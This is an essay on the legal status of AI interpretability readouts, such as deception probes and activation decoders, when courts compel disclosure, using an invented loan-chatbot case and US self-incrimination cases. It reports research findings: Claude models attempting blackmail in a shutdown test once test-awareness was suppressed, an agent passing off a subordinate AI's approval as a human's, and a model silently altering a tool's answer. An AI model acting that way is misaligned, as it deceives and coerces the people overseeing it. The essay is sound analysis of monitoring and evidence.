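# Interpretability readouts of AI models as evidence: their legal status when courts compel disclosure

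## What an interpretability readout is, and when a court would meet one

An interpretability readout is information that a researcher or monitoring program computes from the numbers inside an AI model, as distinct from the text the model gives its users. It may be a single score, a list of labelled components or a sentence of plain English. Readouts began as research tools for spotting behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Companies now run some of them on live products and keep records of the results, which someone in a lawsuit will eventually request.

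Lawyers would then have to decide how to classify a readout. Like a blood-alcohol figure, it comes from something like an instrument. But what it is supposed to show, such as that the model was being deceptive or suspected it was being tested, seems much more like a matter for cross-examination. Much of the legal treatment depends on which comparison is used, and no court appears to have chosen between them.

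### Weights, activations and outputs

A language model is a very large calculation, and its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During training, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights then stay the same unless someone trains the model further, so a saved copy, called a snapshot, will behave the same way years later, apart from the randomness in how it picks words. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so nobody can look up what they mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

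Activations are the numbers a model computes while it handles one input. The model splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then computes a new list from the old one, repeats this through dozens of stages called layers, and uses the last list to work out which word is likely to come next. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the weights implement procedures that take in data, transform the activations step by step and produce an output. The model uses the same weights for every customer but computes a separate set of activations for each conversation.

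Activations also take up a lot of storage. If a model computes 4,096 numbers per token at each of 40 layers, a 300-token exchange produces about 49 million numbers, or roughly 100 megabytes at two bytes each. A company that handles millions of exchanges a day has little reason to keep them all, so its logs probably hold whatever score it computed from the activations rather than the activations themselves.

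A model's outputs are the text it generates. Many recent models write a chain of thought, in which they work through the problem, before they write an answer. The model generates both word by word, and the chain of thought can leave things out, though a lawyer might reasonably mistake it for a view of the model's internal workings.

A model's written output can leave out things that a readout detects. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an activation-to-text decoder, a second model trained to describe the first model's activations in ordinary sentences. Researchers used it to look for signs that Claude was treating a situation as a test. In a safety test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, these signs appeared 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it might be in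 a test. They appeared 26% of the time on a standard set of programming problems, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations with users who had agreed to let the company train on their data.

The gap between tests and real use gives some reason to think the decoder tracks something real, but doesn't prove it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic technical paper behind those figures, says the readings can't be checked against the truth because a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. As an indirect check, the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic, and the measured suspicion fell, as expected. The decoder also makes things up. Given a two-line rhyme about a rabbit, it reported a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can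 catch that mistake by rereading the rhyme, but mistakes about the model's hidden reasoning, which is what a litigant would want the decoder for, are much harder to catch.

A litigant who already has a model's answer and chain of thought may still want a readout, because text alone cannot settle some questions about the model's internal state. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophical paper that uses "admissibility" in a philosophical rather than a legal sense, argues that prompts and replies alone cannot establish that a model's report about itself depends on the state it purports to describe. To establish that, a researcher would have to identify the state independently of the report, then alter it while holding the prompt fixed. Similarly, a transcript can show that a reply was false, but finding out whether the model internally represented the truth at the time requires examining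 its activations.

### A loan, a chatbot and a score of 0.97

A court is most likely to meet a readout that comes from monitoring a deployed model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes, small classifiers trained on activations, into user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. By October 2026, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) described them as increasingly common monitors for deployed models, used to detect things such as whether a reply is harmful or whether the assistant followed its instructions.

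Google uses probes to detect cyber-attack requests in what users type, not dishonesty in Gemini's replies. Researchers have built deception probes, which *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes as assigning a score "purporting to measure deceptive intent". Anthropic has also used internal monitoring to follow up isolated cases of "deception by omission" found while evaluating one of its models before release. The following invented case puts a deception probe on a commercial chatbot, which goes one step beyond what companies have publicly said they do.

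A lender offers its customers a chatbot, which runs on a model that a separate developer maintains. A borrower asks whether she would pay a fee for clearing her loan early. The chatbot wrongly replies that the loan has no early-repayment fee. The developer's monitor runs a probe labelled "deception" on each reply and logs a score of 0.97 for this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two weeks later the developer retrains the model, so the chatbot no longer runs on the weights that produced the reply. The borrower pays off the loan, is charged the fee and sues. She asks for the score, the activations and the old weights.

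The score is a line in a log and is easy to hand over. The activations probably no longer exist, but anyone with the old weights and the exact conversation could recompute them by running the conversation through the model. The old weights are therefore the valuable item, and the one a developer would fight hardest to keep private.

If no snapshot survives, an expert could still feed the conversation to another model and read that model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this with transcripts from Gemini, replaying them through GLM-4.7-Flash and testing its probes on the resulting activations. The probes worked fairly well. Still, such a reading describes how one model processes a record of another's behaviour, and the lender's lawyers would quickly point that out.

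### Can she get it, can she use it, and what is it worth?

Each item on the borrower's list would raise three legal questions: can a court compel someone to hand it over, will the judge admit it as evidence, and how much does it prove? Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) make much the same distinctions in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. Procedural rules govern access to information, evidence rules govern whether it becomes usable proof, and it must then persuade a judge or jury.

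To compel disclosure in a US civil suit, the borrower would rely on discovery, the pre-trial process by which a court can make a party produce evidence. If she sues only the lender, and the lender merely bought the developer's product, the developer has stronger protection against compelled access, as Cen and her co-authors point out. The nature of the material also matters, at least when the state demands it. US law lets the authorities take a suspect's blood by order, but the Fifth Amendment bars them from making him testify against himself. If a readout is like blood, nobody can use that privilege to withhold it. If it is like testimony, someone might try, though it is far from clear who, since a chatbot is not a person and its developer is a company.

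A party that obtains the material may still not be allowed to show it to a jury. Admission depends on, among other things, whether a technical method is reliable and whether an item is really some person's out-of-court statement, which the hearsay rule would tend to exclude. Being denied access can also make it harder to contest admission. Cen and colleagues describe a California case, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, in which a criminal defendant asked for the source code of a DNA-analysis program so that he could challenge the program's reliability at a hearing. The court refused, partly because it considered published descriptions of the method sufficient, so he had to argue about admission without the code. The borrower could likewise have a score but no means of testing the probe that produced it.

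A court would also have to decide how much weight to give a readout. A score of 0.97 reflects how strongly the activations matched a pattern the probe learned from its training examples, not a 97% chance that the chatbot lied. The score means little without the probe's error rates, which can be worse than the headline figures suggest. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* reached 0.979 on AUROC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it caught 56.8% of the transcripts labelled as falsified when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

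Suppose the probe's results at the 2% setting held for the lender's chatbot, and one reply in a hundred were deceptive. Out of 10,000 replies, the probe would flag about 57 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. This estimate is rough because the false alarm rate is measured on single turns and the detection rate on whole transcripts. A score as high as 0.97 presumably deserves more credit than a flag alone, but how much more depends on how often honest replies score that high. Only the developer has that data, and the borrower's list should have included it as a fourth item.

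Even an accurate probe might not be measuring deceit. The chatbot may never have had the loan terms and simply been wrong, or it may have represented the fee internally and denied it anyway. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) warns that earlier tests of deception detectors often failed to distinguish these two cases. It also cites work in which simple probes performed poorly when a sentence changed from affirmative to negative. The chatbot's statement, "there is no early-repayment fee", is negative, so a good defence expert would raise this problem first.

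The borrower can also use the score in a way that avoids most of these problems. A log entry of 0.97 shows that the developer's own system flagged the reply on the day the chatbot gave it. Even if the flag was wrong, the developer had a warning, which may matter to a claim about what it knew or should have done. That claim doesn't depend on proving the chatbot's internal state, but the probe's accuracy still matters, because a developer need not act on warnings from a probe that flags nearly every reply.

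### No ruling yet

Five English-language searches on 4 December 2026, three of the web, one of the news and one of a preprint archive, found no court ruling on whether to compel or admit interpretability readouts. The searches did not cover court dockets or commercial legal databases, so an unreported order may exist. A published ruling is unlikely soon. Cen and colleagues found that many disputes over AI systems end before trial, and that when courts did compel disclosure, the flaws it exposed often led to a settlement.

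The nearest decision concerns a model's outputs. In the copyright litigation that news organisations and authors have brought against OpenAI in New York, a magistrate judge ordered the company late in 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI had to anonymise references to users. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations that touched the plaintiffs' works, but the court held that the others were relevant too, because they bore on the company's fair-use defence. A borrower could use the same reasoning to argue that scores on other customers' replies bear on what her 0.97 means. She would be extending it, though, since the logs contain only text that users typed or ChatGPT wrote back.

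In the same litigation, the court refused to make The New York Times turn over prompts and outputs from its internal AI tool, finding them irrelevant to the core issues and, in any case, too burdensome to review. The law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) that ordinary discovery rules still apply to AI data. Some of the related law is unsettled. In May 2026 a federal court ordered a plaintiff to produce the AI prompts its expert had used to analyse documents, but by 3 June the district court had put the order on hold while it considered an objection, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026).

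The law on a model's internals therefore has to be inferred from related cases about chat logs, DNA software, blood samples and the readings of other machines. The holdings in those cases are law, at least in the courts that follow them. Extending them to a probe score or a set of activations is an argument by analogy, and a judge hearing the borrower's motion would be free to reject it.

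## How a readout is made, from recorded numbers to a claim

A judge deciding whether the borrower's 0.97 is more like a blood sample or a witness's testimony would first need to hear how the developer got from the chatbot's activations to the word "deception". The process has four steps. First, a program records the activations while the model handles the conversation. Second, another calculation, with its own learned numbers, condenses them into a score, a list of components or a sentence. Third, a person or a second model labels the result. Fourth, somebody, most likely an expert witness or a lawyer, states a conclusion, such as that the chatbot knew about the fee and intended to hide it.

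Recording is the step most like a laboratory measurement. Two people who run the same conversation through the same weights should get almost identical activations, apart from small rounding differences between computers. But they have to choose which layer to read and at which word, and that choice can change the result. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied concepts that Anthropic's Claude models represent without writing them down. Their readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly showed the word the model was about to write.

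Making a readout takes more judgement after the recording than during it, and the judgement comes at a different point in each method. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish researchers who pick a concept and look for something inside the model that corresponds to it from researchers who split the model into parts and try to work out what each part does. With a probe, someone picks the concept and labels examples before the calculation, whereas with a sparse autoencoder, someone names the parts afterwards. The difference would matter to a cross-examiner because wrong labels on training examples distort every score the probe produces, while a wrong name for a component misdescribes the numbers without changing them.

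### The arithmetic behind the 0.97

A probe is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The recorded activations, h, are a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The probe has its own list of the same length, w, and one more number, b, which are separate from the model's weights. The program multiplies each activation by the matching entry in w, adds up the results and adds b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), then converts the total, z, to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and the borrower's 0.97 corresponds to a total of about 3.5.

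The values in w come from examples. Researchers collect transcripts, label each one 1 for deceptive or 0 for honest, and record the activations. In the usual method, logistic regression, a computer then looks for the w and b that minimise the sum, over all the examples, of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. An example adds little to the sum if the probe gives it a score near its label, and a great deal if the probe is confidently wrong. Most researchers also penalise large values in w, which discourages the probe from memorising its examples. Deception comes into this procedure only through the labels. If they marked French or bad spelling instead, the same arithmetic would produce a probe for French or bad spelling.

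The mixture of training examples also affects b. Suppose half the developer's training transcripts were deceptive and the probe's scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. A score of 0.97 then means odds of about 32 to 1 that a reply is deceptive. If only one real reply in a hundred is deceptive, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, to roughly 1 to 3, so the probability of deception is about 25%, although the logged score is still 0.97. Even this correction assumes that honest and deceptive replies produce the same spread of scores in real use as in training, which is doubtful.

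Researchers can't see whether a model is being deceptive, so they build examples where they feel sure of the answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain "knowing falsehoods". About three-quarters of them adapt existing datasets by adding a follow-up question. In one group, the assistant has already given an answer that the dataset labels truthful or deceptive. The researchers add a question from the user, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes or no reply. A "yes" after a deceptive answer is presumably a knowing falsehood only if the model processing the transcript represents that answer as false. The researchers also ran games in which models produced their own deceptions, and tested the finished probes on models with hidden goals.

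A simpler method is to give the model a pair of contrasting instructions, such as to answer honestly and to lie, and train the probe to tell the resulting activations apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They take this as a sign that the instructions capture deceptive intent rather than the subject matter of particular lies. A defence expert could argue from the same result that how well a probe works depends largely on a sentence or two written by a researcher.

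A probe's name may also misdescribe its training. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and found that they differed most in what their training data contained. Judging by that data, some that their developers present as deception probes are effectively lie detectors. The chatbot could have misled the borrower just as badly by telling her, truthfully, that many customers pay nothing to clear a loan early. A lie detector might have missed that because the statement was true.

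### Probes on unfamiliar lies

A probe can get a perfect test score without detecting what it was meant to detect. *Rift* (2026) collected honest and lying answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, covering 12 facts in each of three subjects (geography, science and history). Probes trained on one subject and tested on the other two always scored 1.000 on AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance. But because the lies all followed the same template, an ordinary text search might have done as well, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template rather than anything specific to deception.

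Probes do less well when the kind of lie varies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger open model. Each did almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95, on the kind of data it had trained on, and probes for five types of factual truth worked well on one another's data. But both the new probes and earlier researchers' probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, which means telling users what they want to hear, and a category the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on that second category scored about 0.28 on the factual data, which is worse than guessing. Given one true and one false statement, it ranked them the wrong way round about 72% of the time.

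The borrower should worry about the sycophancy failure because she wanted to hear that "there is no early-repayment fee". In the same experiments, the internal directions for sycophantic lying and for other kinds of truth were closer together in base models than in the chat versions, so further training can apparently change what a probe detects.

Better training data fixes much of this. Probes trained on all the categories in the Llama experiments did well on all of them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports a similar recovery on Google's open Gemma 3 models, where probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but failed when the data changed. After the researcher added training examples in varied writing styles, average scores on styles absent from training rose to between 0.979 and 0.983. Natarajan and colleagues are less hopeful about a single detector. Their universal probe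 improved AUC, the same ranking measure, by only 0.032, whereas matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by up to 0.108. The larger gain depended on picking the best probe after seeing the results, although tests on synthetic data suggested that someone who knew the type of deception in advance could do about as well.

These results are compatible, because a probe can work well if its training data included the kind of lie at issue and may fail badly if it didn't. US judges may weigh a probe's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, but that rate means little unless it was measured on conversations like the borrower's. She would need to see the probe's training set as well as its test results.

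### Components that somebody has to name

A sparse autoencoder starts without any labels. It rewrites the activations as a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as h, and c is a constant list. Each f records how strongly that direction is present at this word. Researchers call the method sparse because almost all the f values are zero. During training, the computer adjusts the directions, and the calculation that produces the f values, to make the sum as close to h as it can. It also either penalizes every f above zero or keeps only the k largest and discards the rest. The sum never matches h exactly, so it leaves out some of what the model computed.

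The result is a list of entries such as "component 4,512 is active at strength 7.3", which mean little until someone describes what the component represents. A researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a description such as "hidden charges". The description is an opinion about what those passages have in common, and another reader might have written "small print" or "banking".

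Another autoencoder might not contain component 4,512 at all. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the random starting values. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 components, different runs shared only 30% of them. This is not very surprising mathematically. The activations have 4,096 numbers per word, so the autoencoder has around 32 components for every number it has to reconstruct, and many different sets of components would work. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the components are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

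How much two runs agree depends on the settings. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of components were stable across runs when the setting k was 64, about 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the components that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The others matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. But groups of these unstable components can reflect an underlying structure that each autoencoder divides differently.

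If the borrower's expert found a "hidden charges" component active at the chatbot's reply, and the lender's expert trained a second autoencoder that had no such component, the disagreement wouldn't prove that either expert had made a mistake. The borrower's side would need to show that the component recurs in other autoencoders, but might not have to train dozens of them to do so. *Neighbor Crowding* predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869.

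Experts can also disagree about explanations that don't involve autoencoders. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two published accounts of how the same model performed the same mathematical task. Both appeared valid, but they contradict each other.

### Readouts that come as sentences

An activation-to-text decoder combines the calculation and the labelling in one step, and its output is the kind of evidence a jury would find easiest to follow. Developers train these decoders in two main ways. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained further to answer questions about activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes training it on pairs of activations and answers, with tasks such as classifying a text or predicting the words around a given point. A natural-language autoencoder,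 the kind Anthropic used to look for signs that Claude suspected a test, has two models. One writes a description of an activation, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training favours descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. A description with a false detail could still score well if the rest was informative enough.

*Understanding Confabulation* checks such descriptions by breaking them into separate claims and comparing each with the text the model processed. It also tests how much someone could predict about the text from the description alone. Neither check helps much with claims about a model's unspoken reasoning.

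The wording of a question put to an oracle can shape the resulting claim, much as a leading question can shape a witness's testimony. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gave an oracle activations from three depths of a model and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" In some runs a prefix forced the reply to be one of those two words. The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because the oracle might favour whichever came last. That was careful, but the researchers also chose the verb "believe". Had they asked which setting the text resembled, the oracle might have given the same answer, and nobody would have described it as a belief.

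The oracle's sentence also comes without any indication of how reliable it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of adding one. The researchers used models trained to hold a secret word that never appeared in their outputs, so they knew the right answer, and drew 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. When the examiner could list the possible answers beforehand, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. That may suit a yes-or-no question about a fee, but it suits an open question about motive much less well, because the examiner would have to think of the true motive to include it.

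Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness among the method's problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and report that their improved training brought only marginal gains in capability. They also describe a problem they call text inversion. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle may in effect recover the text and answer from that, as any reader could. For example, an oracle that reported "the reply about the fee is misleading" might be basing its report only on the text of the reply.

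An informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025) shows how hard it can be to tell whether activations add anything. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, an open model, describe the film *Her*, and found three errors among fourteen details. They then gave the oracle the activations and asked whether the model was confident in each statement. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its answer worked about as well, so the researchers did not pursue the idea. One example can't settle much, but a judge might ask why a party needs the developer's internal data if questioning the model gives similar results.

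### Changing an activation to see what depends on it

Probes, autoencoders and decoders can all detect information that a model holds but doesn't use. Activation patching is the usual way to test whether the model uses it. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a different prompt and replaces some of the new activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts towards the first prompt's answer, the activations at those points in the model help to determine the answer.

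Gurnee and colleagues paired a version of this with a readout they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they worked out how a small change in the activations would alter the model's last layer, averaging the effect over a thousand sample texts. The averaged effects form a table J, and the readout is

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

where W is the model's own table for turning its last layer into word scores, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations would, on average, dispose the model to use at some point. Nobody has to invent a label, since every word comes from the model's vocabulary, but someone does have to decide which words on the list are worth reporting.

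The researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant" and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 similar prompts, the swap made the intended answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A broader test, which included swapping animals, months and number words, succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept had barely appeared in the lens.

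Another of their experiments shows that a concept can appear in a readout without affecting what the model does next. The model received a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever task followed. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. An expert could therefore truthfully testify that "fee" was active when the chatbot told the borrower there was no fee, while leaving open whether it had any effect on the reply.

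These are Anthropic's measurements of its own models. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, reproduces a small example on one of them in its explainer *J-Space*. This provides some independent support but does not replicate the figures. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and that they cannot make sense of some of its lists.

### From a list of words to what the model knew

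Even if a patching experiment showed that a concept shaped the reply, concluding that the model "knew" or "intended" something would require much more, and some of the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks.

In one of the safety tests that Gurnee and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, though a prosecutor would call those words intent. The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers suppressed 28 words and fragments of that kind. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The intervention shows that the model's suspicion of a test was one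 reason it had not attempted blackmail. The original runs show that words about coercion can appear in a readout even when the model does not attempt blackmail.

The lens also doesn't show how the words on its list relate to one another. In one audit, "fake" and "fraud" appeared while Claude Opus 4.5 was processing fabricated search results, and the words apparently described what someone else had done. In another, the same two words appeared while Opus 4.6 passed off approval from a subordinate AI agent as a human's, and they apparently described its own conduct. In a third, "secret" appeared when the model had replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one and not mentioned it. A person would have to read the surrounding transcript to judge which of these cases is misconduct.

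In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents a feature of the world if the state carries information about that feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour concerning the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but the map doesn't represent the ink because people don't use that information to navigate. An accurate probe is evidence only for the first condition. Patching, repeated over many differently worded questions, can support the other three. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations amount to beliefs or knowledge, so a court applying a rule about what someone "knew" would have to decide that for itself.

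A model's account of what it intended can also be unreliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put a random word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey first inserted a representation of "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had intended the word, and made up a reason. Inserting the representation after the reply had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but Lindsey had artificially created that state.

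Lindsey also told models that he might plant a thought in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, and none of the production models tested claimed to notice anything in 100 trials with nothing planted. Random patterns, which have no known meaning, had to be added at higher strength and were detected in 9 of 100 trials. In that narrow setting, a model's claim to have noticed something is informative, but its denial is very weak evidence that nothing was planted.

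Later work found much the same with open models. One follow-up, led by Macar and Li Yang, reported modest detection rates, no false alarms, and no such ability in models before the training that turns them into assistants. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something is odd even when they can't reliably say what it is. A chatbot that told the borrower "something felt wrong about my answer" might therefore be right, even if any details it added were wrong.

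| Readout or test | What someone measures | Where judgement enters | What someone then infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | How closely activations match a pattern in labelled examples | Before the calculation, in choosing and labelling the examples | The reply was deceptive |
| Sparse autoencoder component | How strongly one direction contributes to a sum that approximates the activations | Afterwards, when a person or model names the component | The model was representing "hidden charges" |
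| Jacobian lens word list | Which words the activations tend, on average, to make the model say | In selecting words from the list and deciding what they refer to | The model was considering fraud |
| Activation-to-text decoder | The sentence a second model generates from the activations | In the decoder's training, the wording of any question and the decoder's own output | The model believed a fee applied |
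| Activation patching | How the output changes after a researcher alters the activations | In choosing what to alter and what counts as a relevant change | The model relied on the fee when it replied |

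## Physical evidence or testimony: where courts draw the line

An interpretability readout is a set of numbers from which people infer what a model knew or intended. Police make the same kind of inference about human beings when they take a reading from a suspect's body and draw a conclusion about his mind. In the United States, disputes over when they may do so arise mainly under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from compelling anyone "in any criminal case to be a witness against himself".

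The borrower's lawsuit is civil, and the privilege against self-incrimination matters most in criminal cases. Suppose instead that the chatbot gave thousands of customers the same false answer about the fee, and a prosecutor investigating fraud demands the developer's material. A suspect who wants to refuse must show that the demand compels him, that the result could incriminate him, and that the material is testimonial, meaning that it communicates a fact or belief. (The word has a different meaning in the law on a defendant's right to cross-examine witnesses.) A company can't claim the privilege, and it is doubtful whether any person could claim it over a chatbot's internals, but the privilege cases are still the best guide to how judges distinguish measuring a mind from questioning one.

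### Blood, bank forms and a sixth birthday

The modern rule comes from *Schmerber v. California* (1966). Schmerber was in hospital after a crash in a car he had apparently been driving. A police officer who smelled alcohol on him told a doctor to take a blood sample, and the doctor did so although Schmerber refused on his lawyer's advice. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the police had compelled him and that the result incriminated him, but it upheld his conviction because he had communicated nothing. His participation, "except as a donor, was irrelevant to the results of the test", which depended on chemical analysis alone.

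Justice Hugo Black dissented. He wrote that the whole point of the test was to let a witness tell the jury that Schmerber was drunk, so it was clearly communicative. The majority replied in a footnote that all evidence is communicative in that sense. It said the privilege covers only communication by the person claiming it, and so doesn't cover a laboratory's report about him.

The majority then warned about lie detectors, which measure changes in the body during questioning. It said such tests seem to collect physical evidence but "may actually be directed to eliciting responses which are essentially testimonial". Judging a person's guilt from his physiological responses, "whether willed or not", would offend the spirit of the Fifth Amendment. The case involved no lie detector, so the remark doesn't bind later courts, though they still quote it. US courts have also questioned whether lie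 detectors work, which is a separate objection.

The U.S. Supreme Court defined testimonial communication in *Doe v. United States* (1988). A grand jury was investigating a man for suspected fraud, and banks in the Cayman Islands and Bermuda wouldn't release account records without their customer's consent. A court ordered him to sign a form directing any bank where he might have an account to disclose its records. The Supreme Court held that signing was not testimonial because a testimonial communication must "explicitly or implicitly, relate a factual assertion or disclose information", and the government had worded the form so that his signature didn't admit that any account existed.

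Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, wrote that the state might force a man to surrender the key to a strongbox but couldn't force him to reveal the combination to his wall safe. The majority accepted the comparison but decided the signature was more like the key.

Under *Doe*, evidence can count as physical even when the state wants it for the information it contains, although the blood case could be read to mean otherwise. The court distinguished making a suspect serve as evidence from making him disclose facts. Nobody in the case disputed that the privilege left the contents of the bank records unprotected. But handing over documents can itself be testimonial, because the person who does it admits that they exist, that he has them and that they are genuine.

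In *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court found both physical evidence and testimony in a single videotape. Police had arrested Muniz for drunk driving and filmed him answering questions. He slurred his words, and when an officer asked for the date of his sixth birthday, he said he didn't know. The court held that the slurring was physical evidence, like the sound of a voice, but that the answer about the birthday was testimonial because it was an assertion about what he believed the date to be. The police wanted to learn that belief rather than the date itself.

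Pennsylvania argued that the answer revealed only how Muniz's brain was functioning, and that this was as physical as the make-up of his blood. A prosecutor would probably make the same argument about activations. The court replied that this "addresses the wrong question". A conclusion about someone's brain can rest on physical evidence or on testimony, depending on how the police reached it. The result of a blood alcohol test is physical evidence, but a man's admission under police questioning that he has been drinking heavily is testimony, even though both support the same conclusion.

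The court protected the birthday answer because Muniz faced a version of the choice once forced on suspects in the Star Chamber, an old English court. Under oath, those suspects had to accuse themselves, commit perjury or be held in contempt, which American judges call the "cruel trilemma". Muniz had to either admit that he didn't know the date or give one he didn't believe.

Four of the nine justices disagreed on this point. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the birthday question tested mental coordination, just as the roadside balance tests had measured physical coordination. Since the police could examine a man's blood for the effects of alcohol, he saw no reason they couldn't also examine "the functioning of Muniz's mental processes." With a fifth vote, this view would have made it much easier for the state to argue that testing a mind is like testing blood.

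### A thumb on a phone

Police can often open a locked phone by putting its owner's thumb on the sensor. Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on whether this is more like taking his fingerprints or making him reveal his passcode.

In the Ninth Circuit case *USA v. Payne* (2024), California officers stopped a man on parole in his car, and he refused to give them his phone's passcode. By his account, which the government accepted for the appeal, an officer then grabbed his thumb and unlocked the phone with it. The court held that this took no "cognitive exertion" from Payne and put it in the same category as a blood draw. The officer could have done it if Payne had been unconscious. Payne had argued that the law should protect a thumb used to unlock a phone because it protects a passcode that does the same job. The court called this reasoning a fallacy because the privilege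 depends on whether a suspect has to disclose the contents of his mind, not on whether the act unlocks the phone.

In *United States v. Brown* (2025), the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way about the phone of Peter Schwartz, who was prosecuted over the attack on the US Capitol. An FBI agent had ordered him to open the phone, and he had put his thumb on it. The judges found that his act expressed several thoughts, including that he knew how to open the phone and that his thumb was the password.

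They gave two explanations of how a bodily act can be testimonial. The first drew on the lie detector, where they described a racing heartbeat as a "physical representation" of a thought such as "what I said is false". That thought would be testimonial if the police had made the suspect say it. The second was that a testimonial act conveys its incriminating message without additional information. A laboratory has to analyse blood, and an examiner has to compare handwriting with another sample, but an open phone shows at once that the suspect has access to it.

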